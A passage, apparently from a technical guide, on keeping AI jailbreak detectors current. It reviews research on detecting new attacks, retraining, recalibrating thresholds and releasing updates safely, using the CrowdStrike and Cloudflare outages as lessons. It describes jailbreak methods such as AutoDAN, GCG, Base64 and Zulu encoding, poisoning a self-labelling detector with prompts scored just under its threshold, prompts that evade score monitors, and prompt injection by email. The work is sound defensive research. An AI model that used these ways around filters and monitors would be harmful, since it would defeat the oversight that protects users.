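Active monitoring also did better on a real held-out test. The researchers generated attacks that don't appear in the benchmark, using AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search automatically for text that breaks a model's safeguards. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, active monitoring caught 51% from AutoDAN and 79% from GCG. The self-labelled detector caught only 10% and 14%, though it had missed well under 1% of the attacks in the benchmark, so its headline figures are best read as results for familiar attacks. Many of active monitoring's misses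 occurred at the second step, because GPT-4o-mini had trouble separating the trick from the request when part of the prompt was gibberish.

The researchers then combined the methods by running active monitoring on everything the self-labelled detector had passed. The share of missed attacks fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. At the company's volume, that would mean about 1,000 extra false alerts a day to catch one more attack every ten days. For familiar attacks, the small gain doesn't justify the extra alerts. Piet and colleagues suggest instead using active monitoring to flag possible new jailbreaks for human analysts, who would add the confirmed ones to the detector's training data. Those examples could also be used to generate variants, as in rapid response.

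Active monitoring works only when the moderation tool flags an answer as harmful. The manual jailbreak produced a handbook-style technical explanation, which a tool that mainly detects abuse, violence and similar content might have missed.

### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

An unfamiliar prompt is another possible warning sign, and a filter can detect it before the chatbot gives a harmful answer. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a filter that treats unfamiliar prompts as possible new attacks and learns from them. They worked with Transurban, a toll road company with a customer service chatbot in Australia. They first tested Meta's LlamaGuard-8B filter on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72 in plain language and 12 after the researchers encoded them in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

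AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, which the researchers trained on about 19,000 short prompts to separate safe from unsafe ones. For a new prompt x, the filter averages the activations in one of the model's later layers and measures how far the result f(x) lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the class average, and Σ measures how much the activations normally vary, individually and together. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. If a prompt is farther from the nearer class than 99% of the training prompts are, the filter marks it as unfamiliar and updates itself. The update uses LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights.

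To test the trigger, Yang and colleagues rewrote 1,050 harmful requests with ten jailbreak methods. The filter flagged 95.5% of them as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, or 3.5%. At that rate, it would flag about 35,000 ordinary prompts a day in the company's traffic.

The ten methods in the 95.5% result may not all have been new to the filter, because during training the researchers had shown it 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection as examples of unfamiliar text. The filter may also have been reacting partly to length. The ordinary training prompts were shorter than 100 characters, to match what Transurban's customers usually type, while many jailbreaks run to several paragraphs.

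A developer that has already retrained on several attacks faces a harder task, with lower detection rates, because a new jailbreak is harder to tell from old jailbreaks than from ordinary questions, such as those about toll invoices. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can tell when a stream of attack prompts comes from a method the developer has not seen before. One detector compares the ten most recent prompts with each known method and raises an alarm if none of the methods fits for three steps in a row. It found 45.8% of the new sources. Another, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, found 64.8%, though prompts from an attacker's previous method affect its results for longer.

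Ming and colleagues at Sangfor also tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from the company's customer traffic. The trigger never fired on two of them, which were false claims about territory and misinformation that could cause physical harm. The researchers' explanation is that these prompts were harmful but looked like ordinary questions. On the other four threats, the trigger marked only 20% to 60% of the prompts as unfamiliar. The researchers were comparing a competing method with their own product, but their explanation follows directly from how the trigger works, since it fires only on prompts that look unfamiliar.

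Once the trigger fires, the filter learns quickly. Each update uses a single prompt, and after each update Yang and colleagues tested the filter on 50 other prompts made with the same method. The filter reached its best recall on the median attack after two updates, and on the slowest after 38. LlamaGuard, updated the same way, needed a median of four and at most 44. Base64 and translation into Zulu were among the slowest attacks to learn, and the filter often levelled off at a lower recall on them.

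These tests measure how well the filter learns a jailbreak method it has just seen, so they give little evidence of how it would handle the next one. The researchers also updated the filter only with jailbreaks that the trigger had correctly flagged. In a live service, the trigger would also fire on harmless but unusual prompts, such as a customer's message in another language, and the filter might learn to block them.

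### What a detector forgets

An update can also make a detector worse at cases it used to handle correctly. Machine learning researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) lists it as a drawback of continually updating one shared filter for every new threat.

Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on the 954 ordinary prompts, 314 safe and 640 unsafe, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. The median F1 was 85% after the updates and changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points during them. LlamaGuard-8B scored 80%, as did a version of AdaptiveGuard in which the researchers updated all the weights.

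The stability is encouraging, but F1 is a weak measure on this test set. Assuming that unsafe prompts count as the positive class, a filter that flagged all 954 prompts would score about 80%, and the two comparison filters may have flagged nearly all of them. F1 also doesn't give a separate false positive rate, so it is unclear how many of the 314 safe prompts AdaptiveGuard blocked before and after the updates. The researchers also reset the filter before each new attack, so any damage could not accumulate across the ten attacks.

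Yang and colleagues did run one experiment without resets, in which they trained a single filter on all ten attacks in sequence. It caught 100% of the test prompts for each attack, or 98% on average when they stopped each round of training early. They take this as evidence that the filter retains what it learned from earlier attacks, but they tested each attack right after the filter had trained on it. To measure forgetting, they would have had to retest the first attack after the tenth.

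Sangfor's filter went through six rounds of updates between April and June 2026, each for a different threat, and Ming and colleagues retested every version on all the earlier threats. By the end, the largest drop in F1 on any threat since its own update was 0.6 points. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored at most 0.3 points below the original, and it beat the original on most of them. One benchmark fell by about 3 points after the fourth round and later recovered, so a developer that checks only the final version could miss a temporary drop like this.

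The good result is probably due to Sangfor training a fresh copy of the base model in each round instead of patching the current filter. It trains on the examples retained from every round so far, which takes about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Piet and colleagues also retrain on all accumulated data, and they note that the training set keeps growing, which raises the cost. For a small filter, that cost seems acceptable.

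### Attackers who respond to the detector

Piet and colleagues studied only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with many requests. They also assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor adapt to it. The attacks in the benchmark changed because people were looking for ways past ChatGPT and similar models. Nobody in the data was probing this detector, so attacks on a detector in use may change too quickly for self-labelling to work. The abstract of *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* cites recent work in which attackers who revised their prompts after each attempt got past even the strongest filters that judge one prompt at a time. It proposes comparing batches of prompts with normal traffic, since a long series of attempts can stand out when no single prompt does.

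Automatic updates also give an attacker a way to influence the training data. Someone could send many prompts that score just below the threshold of a detector that labels its own training data, wait for it to learn them as harmless, and then go slightly further. Malware researchers face the same problem with their self-labelling systems. *ADAPT* (2025), which describes one such system, warns that planted samples can make it reinforce its wrong predictions, and calls defence against targeted poisoning an open problem.

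For this reason, Sangfor has people start every round. Its staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and choosing at least 30 examples. The rest of the update runs automatically, and the whole round takes 16 to 24 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats this way. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language that the models writing its training examples had too little data on, and staff took over.

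## Updating baselines and alert thresholds when traffic changes

A detector can go out of date when ordinary users change, even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose the company in the example keeps a baseline of how often customers send near-identical prompts, and then starts selling a batch service. Translation agencies begin sending the same instruction with hundreds of different documents, and the detector flags all of them as suspicious. The company has to update its baseline, and probably its alert threshold, because more attack examples would not fix this.

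### Learning what is normal now

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a system for updating anomaly detectors when normal activity changes. These detectors train only on normal activity and flag whatever deviates from it, so they can detect attacks that nobody has seen before. A software patch or a new type of device can change what normal activity looks like, and the detector then raises false alarms and misses attacks. Retraining on a fixed schedule takes a lot of labelling, and staff cannot easily tell when an update is due.

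OWAD begins by converting scores to ranks, because raw scores tend to bunch together. In the researchers' example, a higher score means a more normal record. Five old records score 0.99, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. OWAD replaces each score with the share of known normal records that score no higher, which gives 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Five new records score 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.90. The two groups' raw scores look similar, but two of the new scores are below every old score, so they get a rank of zero.

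The system then sorts the old and new ranks into two histograms and measures how far apart they are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) log [P(b) ÷ Q(b)]

Here P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of each group's records that fall in bin b. The result is zero if the histograms match. OWAD uses a permutation test to check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The test shuffles the records between the two groups many times and recalculates the divergence each time. If very few shuffles give a divergence as large as the original, the traffic has probably changed.

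Nobody has labelled the new records yet, so attacks may have caused the change, and a person has to read some of them. To keep that number small, OWAD searches for a mixture of old and new records whose histogram matches the new traffic, favouring old records because staff have already checked them. In the example, it keeps three old records and adds two new ones, so a person reads two records instead of five and discards any attacks. Analysts can also see which two old records no longer represent normal activity. New records that score outside the old range always go to a person.

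The selected records become the baseline for the next round, so a new record enters the baseline only after a person has looked at it. This avoids the main danger of the self-labelling detector in the previous section, provided that the reviewer recognises attacks and the original baseline was clean.

Training the model only on the newly normal records could make it forget activity that is still normal. OWAD discourages this by adding a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

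new loss = ordinary loss + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

In this formula, θᵢ is one of the model's parameters before the update and θᵢ* is the same parameter afterwards. Ωᵢ measures how much the parameter matters for the old records, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. An earlier method gave all old records equal weight when it calculated Ωᵢ, so it also protected outdated knowledge. OWAD gives little weight to the old records it dropped, so the model can forget them.

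Han and colleagues tested the system on ten years of network traffic collected at Kyoto University, 214 days of supercomputer logs and 58 days of login records from an internal computer network. They report that it adapted better than existing methods and needed less labelling. They also tried it on logs from an electric power control system. In the main tests, they collected data at five or ten later dates, split each batch at random, updated the model on one half and tested it on the other. These tests therefore measure how well an updated model fits current traffic, but not how well it would perform until the next update.

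### Setting a threshold from harmless scores

Once the company has a fresh baseline, it can use conformal calibration to set a threshold with a known false positive rate. Suppose it has scores for 1,000 recent harmless requests, where a higher score now means a more suspicious request, and wants to flag at most 1% of harmless traffic. Staff sort the scores from smallest to largest and calculate a position:

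(1 − 0.01) × (1,000 + 1) = 990.99, rounded up to 991

The threshold is the 991st smallest score, and any request that scores above it raises an alert. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next harmless request. If that request comes from the same kind of traffic and there are no ties, it is equally likely to land in any of 1,001 positions among the other scores. Ten of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alert is 10 in 1,001, just under 1%. With the 990th score as the threshold, the chance would be 11 in 1,001, slightly over the target.

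The method works for any detector, however its scores are distributed. Its guarantee holds only while new harmless traffic resembles the old, so the company would have to recalibrate after launching the batch service. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. With a single sample of 1,000 scores, the actual false positive rate would usually lie somewhere between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 scores, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The calculation uses only harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will catch.

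Undetected attacks in the baseline can raise the threshold so much that similar attacks are missed. Suppose the 20 highest of the 1,000 scores came from attacks that nobody noticed. They occupy positions 981 to 1,000, so the threshold at position 991 is now the score of an attack. If those 20 attacks happened again, 11 of them would no longer raise an alert.

| | Attacks left in the baseline | Attacks removed |
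|---|---|---|
| Scores in the baseline | 1,000 | 980 |
| Position of the threshold | 991st smallest | 972nd smallest |
| Attacks flagged, out of 20 | 9 | 20 |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 980 | 0 | 8 |

The contaminated baseline also produces fewer false alerts, so staff could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

In the company's traffic, where 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 requests has only about a one in ten chance of containing any attack. Twenty attacks are plausible if the sample comes from a narrow slice of traffic, such as new accounts during a wave of attacks. With a stricter target, fewer undetected attacks can distort the threshold. At a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest of the 1,000 scores, so a single undetected attack could set it.

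The company should therefore remove every known incident record before it refreshes a baseline. The 40 manual jailbreak conversations scored too low to affect the threshold much, but they would distort the baseline for near-identical prompts.

Staff in a hurry might also remove too much, discarding every request that raised an alert without checking which were attacks. If the original 1,000 requests were all harmless, this would delete the nine highest scores, and the new threshold would be the 983rd smallest of the original scores. Seventeen of the original requests would then score above it, for a false positive rate of about 1.7%. The rate would keep rising if staff did this at every refresh, so reviewers need to put false alerts back into the baseline.

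### Detecting a change in the scores

A company can monitor the detector's scores to decide when to recalibrate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such a monitor in 800 configurations, which combined four detectors, five kinds of traffic change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. Two of the detectors were small models with 86 million parameters. The others were Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, and Google's ShieldGemma, with 9 billion.

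The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the early scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 harmless streams, recording the highest value on each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

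Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 configurations. Leong counted 694 of these (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the monitor raised an alarm before the change began, or on a matching stream with no change, or both. With the smaller window, a valid detection took 39.7 prompts on average.

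Detection speed depended on both the detector and the kind of change. ShieldGemma's scores revealed paraphrased requests after about 86 prompts, while a small detector based on the DeBERTa model needed only 28. For harmful requests with an automatically generated suffix, ShieldGemma was faster, needing 28 prompts compared with 37 for the DeBERTa detector. Monitor settings tuned on one detector may therefore not suit another.

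False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams, depending on the detector. Some of those prompts were also used to set the alarm level, so the rates on fresh traffic could be higher. If these rates held for a service with a million requests a day, it would have roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily, so a large service would need a stricter setting.

The changes were also far more abrupt than most that a company would see, with traffic going from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. When Leong simulated a steady trickle of attacks among harmless prompts, the attacks had to make up about 20% of the traffic before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Attacks make up 0.01% of the company's requests, and even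 a tenfold increase would be far below either level. The company might do better to monitor small groups of accounts, where a few attackers could produce much of the traffic.

A monitor that uses only scores also tends to miss attacks that evade the detector. Leong tested this monitor on 22 attack prompts designed to get low scores from the DeBERTa detector, and it missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

An alarm doesn't show what kind of change has occurred. In one of the five kinds of change, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so two thirds of these examples contained no harmful passage. The monitor still raised alarms because the remaining text differed from the earlier prompts. A company that automatically added new traffic to its baseline after every alarm would risk treating attacks as normal, since the new traffic was mainly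 attacks in most of the 800 configurations. Leong advises using alarms to decide what to investigate, not to trigger enforcement automatically.

Leong's clearest evidence for refreshing a baseline comes from harmless traffic. The monitor for the DeBERTa detector, calibrated on one source of harmless prompts, had a false alarm rate of 4.3%. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations, the rate rose to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Real traffic might be harder, because Leong had first removed every harmless prompt that the detector scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts.

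### Where recalibration failed

Leong also tested a way to recalibrate without labelling new prompts. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to the old, labelled calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic. It judges resemblance by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using the detector's internal activations. It then recalculates the conformal threshold with these weights.

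The experiment targeted 90% coverage rather than the company's 1% false positive rate. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set of labels the system returns. The set can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and the system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. The table shows approximate coverage after each change, first with the old calibration and then with the new weights.

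| Detector | Before the change | Paraphrased requests | Public jailbreaks | Generated suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40%, then 79% | 83%, then 99% | 59%, then 61% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37%, then 37% | 79%, then 81% | 90%, then 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17%, then 19% | 54%, then 56% | 63%, then 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19%, then 20% | 69%, then 77% | 47%, then 53% |

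Only the DeBERTa detector on public jailbreaks fell below the target and then recovered. The three other detectors barely improved on paraphrased requests.

The cause was the classifier that compares old and new prompts. The large detectors describe each prompt with more than 3,500 numbers, and there were only 300 calibration prompts. With so many numbers to choose from, the classifier could separate old from new perfectly, so it concluded that no old prompt resembled the new traffic. Every old prompt got the minimum weight. Since equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights, the recalibration did very little, and nothing in the system reported an error. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, is also misleading here:

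effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

When all 300 weights wᵢ are equal, the result is 300, the highest possible value. It looks healthy although the method has failed.

Compressing the activations to 32 numbers before the comparison largely solved the problem on public jailbreaks, raising coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma, just short of the target. The problem returned for ShieldGemma with 64 numbers and for both with 128. Leong did not measure whether compression restores coverage on the other kinds of change.

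Even the successes are hard to interpret. Reweighting assumes that only the mix of prompts changes and that similar prompts keep the same label, but the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained. A system that returned both labels for every prompt would have 100% coverage but send every prompt to a reviewer, so the 99% in the table may have required a lot of staff time.

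### A separate threshold for each prompt

A fixed threshold can be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others even when traffic is stable. In *RLShield*, Tong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose a threshold for each prompt. The model bases its choice on the prompt's meaning, length, predictability and tone, and on whether the prompt contains words from a list of harmful terms. During training, it earned a reward when its threshold led to the correct decision and a penalty when it led to a wrong one. The reward was larger, up to a limit, when the prompt's score was well clear of the threshold.

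The researchers compared these thresholds with a fixed one on three collections of labelled prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B to produce the scores.

| Test collection | Precision, fixed | Precision, adaptive | Recall, fixed | Recall, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.2% | 89.2% | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| XSTest | 87.0% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 82.5% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 87.2% |

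The adaptive thresholds improved precision on all three collections, but recall improved only on WildGuardTest and fell on the other two. XSTest contains 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, so the percentage changes there represent small numbers of prompts. False alerts on XSTest fell from about 29 to 9, while 11 more unsafe prompts got through.

RLShield adapts to differences between prompts but does not update itself as traffic changes. Its threshold model learns from labelled prompts and then stays fixed. It also relies on a library of about 50,000 known safe and unsafe prompts, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge may become outdated as new jailbreaks appear. When they trained the threshold model on WildGuard and tested it on ToxicChat, F1 was 69.5%, compared with 78.8% after training on ToxicChat. The fixed threshold had scored 70.7%, so most or all of the advantage disappeared. An attacker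 might also be able to influence the threshold, since the length and tone of a prompt are easy to change.

F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, and by that measure the adaptive thresholds did better on XSTest. A company filtering insults might accept 11 more misses for 20 fewer false alerts, but one filtering requests for help with weapons probably would not. Conformal calibration involves a similar choice, because it keeps the share of harmless requests that reviewers must read roughly constant, while the number of missed attacks can rise without anyone noticing. The company could instead set its threshold to catch a fixed share of known attacks, but its review workload would grow whenever harmless traffic started to look more suspicious. With the figures from the start of the example, the lower threshold would require nearly 190 hours of review for each additional attack caught.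 Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attack could do, so the company may need different thresholds for different subjects.

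## Detection updates that caused outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Once the chatbot company has recalibrated or retrained its detector, it still has to deploy the new version, and a faulty release can do more damage than the attack it targets. Two outages from outside AI illustrate this risk. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects intrusions, crashed millions of computers with a routine update to its detection rules. In December 2025 Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, made some of them unreachable while defending them against a new vulnerability.

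### CrowdStrike and the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways. One was to release new versions of the software, including its machine learning models. CrowdStrike tested these versions extensively, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

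Rapid Response Content consists of patterns of suspicious behaviour that the installed software looks for. CrowdStrike released it several times a day because attackers' techniques change faster than a company can test and distribute new software. An automatic validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it to customers without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike stressed that these files are configuration data, not code, but a bad file can do as much harm as bad code because software in the kernel reads it.

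Windows programs use named pipes to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the update of 19 July targeted malicious pipes that the company had recently observed in common command-and-control frameworks, the toolkits intruders use to direct computers they have broken into. The sensor had been able to inspect named pipes since February. The definition of the patterns used to inspect them listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

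The mismatch did no harm for months, because every earlier pattern had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. One of the two new patterns specified what field 21 had to contain. When the sensor tried to read that value, it read past the end of the list into invalid memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows how the fault got past each check.

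| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test in March | The test pattern matched any value |
| Four earlier releases | None used field 21 |
| Content Validator, July | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

The validator, the last check before release, compared the new file with the 21 fields in the definition rather than the 20 values that the sensor's code supplied. CrowdStrike also relied on the March test and the earlier successes. Apparently nobody loaded the new patterns into a working sensor, which would very likely have crashed the test machine within minutes.

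CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many belonged to organisations that run essential services. In a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), members of Congress recalled that airlines had grounded flights and hospitals had cancelled surgeries, and cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

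Some of CrowdStrike's fixes prevent only this fault, such as making the validator accept only a wildcard in field 21 and correcting the number of values that the sensor supplies. Other fixes also catch similar mistakes. The software that builds the sensor now checks the number of fields for every type of pattern, automated tests try a specific value in each field, and CrowdStrike tests every new pattern before release.

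Staged rollout offers some protection against faults that nobody anticipated. CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small trial group, often called a canary, and then to successively larger groups. After each step, it waits and checks for crashes, slow performance and jumps in false positives. Adam Meyers told Congress that this system was in use by September, two months after the outage (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). Even with staging, the company was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day (IT Brew, *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage*, 2024).

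At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007 and had then introduced gradual releases and automatic rollback. CrowdStrike already staged its software releases, but had not done so for the files it changed most often.

### Cloudflare and the unused test tool

On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a vulnerability that soon became known as React2Shell. An attacker could run code on a vulnerable server with a single web request, without logging in. Cloudflare had advance warning. Cloudflare (2025) announced the same day that its firewall had been blocking such requests since the previous afternoon and that it had not yet seen any attempted attacks.

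The firewall held up to 128 KB of a request in memory and could inspect only that part. Many React sites accept requests of up to 1 MB, so the firewall could miss an attack in the rest. Engineers began raising the limit through Cloudflare's gradual release system. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off on 5 December.

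That second change caused the outage. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers made the change through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure and used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the inner set. Because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, the code that ran next tried to read that set's results, which did not exist, and servers returned an error message instead of the website.

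The failure affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy software and a particular set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. The outage lasted about 25 minutes:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers switch off the test tool |
| 08:48 | The change reaches the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
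| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | Service returns |

Staff reversed the change in about a minute once they started, but most of the outage occurred in the 21 minutes between the alerts and the decision to reverse it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, acknowledges that the company's access controls had kept staff from tools they needed.

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, lasting about two hours and ten minutes. The trigger was an automatic update to a machine learning classifier that identifies bots, which is even closer to the chatbot company's situation. That update had also gone to the whole network at once. Cloudflare then planned to release configuration changes gradually, but it had not finished this work when the December outage happened 17 days later. It believes gradual releases would have helped prevent that outage.

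Cloudflare paused all changes to its network after the second outage. In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had completed the plan. Most internal configuration changes now reach the network in steps, with automatic rollback if error rates or other measures get worse. Cloudflare also set up emergency access to 18 important internal services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff. It says the November update would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure. This is plausible, but it is the company's own prediction and concerns a fault it already understands.

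### Testing a release on ordinary traffic

Both companies had tested the individual parts and then released a combination that nobody had run. A similar mismatch could occur in a jailbreak detector. If a retrained version scores every request somewhat higher and the alert threshold stays at 0.80, the detector may block thousands of customers even though it distinguishes attacks from harmless requests as well as before. Staff would find this problem by running the exact version they intend to release, with its real settings, on a day of ordinary requests.

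Staged rollout then limits the damage from problems that this test misses, but it works better for crashes than for a modest loss of accuracy. If the chatbot company sends 1% of its traffic to the new detector, the detector will receive about 417 requests an hour. Staff would notice almost immediately if it blocked all of them. But if its false positive rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would expect 0.8 false alerts in the first hour instead of 0.4, which is far too few to reveal the change. Even after a full day, they would expect only 20 instead of 10.

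Shadow deployment, which Anthropic used for its own classifiers, would reveal the problem sooner. If the new detector scores all the company's traffic without blocking anything, the expected numbers after one hour are about 83 and 42. It makes sense to do this before the staged rollout. Neither method measures recall well, since a 1% group would receive about one attack a day. To measure it, staff still need the archived and held-out attacks from their earlier tests.

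The choice of trial group also matters. Cloudflare releases software to its employees first and then to a growing share of customers, starting with free customers. The December fault affected customers with the Cloudflare Managed Ruleset, which is offered to paying customers, while free customers get a separate ruleset. A trial with only free customers might therefore have missed the fault. The chatbot company should include some of its translation agencies and other unusual customers in the first group, because an update is most likely to go wrong on traffic like theirs.

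### Reversing a bad update

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. Staff at the affected organisations initially had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs three days later, and about 99% of sensors were back online ten days after the outage. Cloudflare recovered much faster because the fault was on its own servers. A chatbot company that runs its own detector can also recover quickly if it keeps the previous version ready and staff can reach the controls during an outage.

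The chatbot company also has to decide in advance what happens if the detector stops working. Cloudflare's systems now fall back on the last configuration that worked. If there is none, each service either lets traffic through without the check or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. Letting traffic through is usually sensible for a bot filter, but if a filter on weapons questions failed, it would let attackers ask those questions unchecked. The company might therefore prefer to refuse those subjects until the old detector is running again. Going back to the old detector also reopens the gap that the update closed, so staff may need a temporary measure, such as suspending the accounts that used the jailbreak.

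### When an attack is already under way

Testing an update keeps the old safeguard in place for longer, and attackers can move quickly. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit the React vulnerability within hours of its disclosure. Paganini's *AWS* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud division also saw attacks within hours. In Japan, JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes many groups using the flaw within days. A rule that took a week to release would have come far too late. Cloudflare's rules against the flaw matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, though some of these came from security teams scanning for vulnerable sites.

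Still, neither outage came from a change urgently needed to stop an attack. CrowdStrike called its update part of regular operations, and its preliminary review gives the purpose as gathering data on possible new techniques. Delaying the update a few hours to test it on a trial group would probably have left customers little worse off. Cloudflare's blocking rule had been live for more than two days when the outage began. Engineers were gradually releasing the larger memory limit, which did add protection, but the change they sent everywhere at once added none.

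Even the gradual increase was probably less urgent than it seemed. Of the requests that triggered Cloudflare's React rules, 99% were no larger than 66.5 KB, about half the old limit. This supports the decision not to rush the increase, though it may still have been needed because more attackers might have turned to larger requests if the limit had stayed the same.

The chatbot company can estimate the harm from waiting in a similar way. It found 40 manual jailbreak conversations over three weeks, so taking a day over the release would let through about two more. If the jailbreak spread and added 900 attacks a day, a day's delay could let through 900 and an hour's delay about 38. A faulty detector that blocked every request for 25 minutes would turn away about 17,000 customers' requests, nearly all of them harmless. Which is worse depends on what the jailbreak provides, because two usable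 answers about weapons could matter more than 17,000 interrupted conversations, while 900 rude jokes probably would not.

A failure as serious as CrowdStrike's is rare. The company says it had operated for a decade without one, which would be about 11,000 releases even at three updates a day. Such a small risk may be worth taking for a single urgent fix, but it accumulates when a company sends out several updates a day by the fast route. That is a good reason to keep the fast route for emergencies. Cloudflare judges that releasing a change to the whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

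The company therefore needs a separate procedure for emergency rules and a clear definition of what qualifies, because the label alone doesn't show that a change is urgent. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) records an "Emergency" release on 3 December that changed only the description of the React rule, not its detection logic. A stricter definition would admit only changes that block an attack already in progress or expected within hours. Staff would still test the new rule on a sample of ordinary requests and a small share of live traffic, but for ten minutes instead of a day, with one person watching the results and ready to reverse it. The rule should also be as narrow as possible and expire after a few days unless it passes the full tests.

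Releasing an update quickly also doesn't remove the need for later ones. Cloudflare had to add more rules for React2Shell when it found ways around the first one. CrowdStrike now lets customers take new content as soon as it is available, receive it later or decline it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports Meyers's warning that those who wait will lack the latest information about threats. A chatbot's users don't have this choice, because the company decides when a new detector starts to block their requests.

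## Training agents on newly found prompt injection attacks

Suppose the company now lets its chatbot read customers' email and act on it. An attacker no longer needs an account with the company, because an ordinary email to one of its customers can carry a prompt injection. Filtering incoming email would help, but the model itself still wouldn't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. Training can reduce this weakness if the developer has many examples of attacks that work. If the developer waits for real attacks, it gets those examples only after customers' agents have obeyed an attacker.

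Google and OpenAI have built automated testers to attack their own agents. The developer retrains the agent on the attacks that succeed, and the testers then search for attacks on the new version. This cycle can begin before any outsider has attacked, whereas rapid response generates variants of a jailbreak that somebody has already used.

### Google's automated testers

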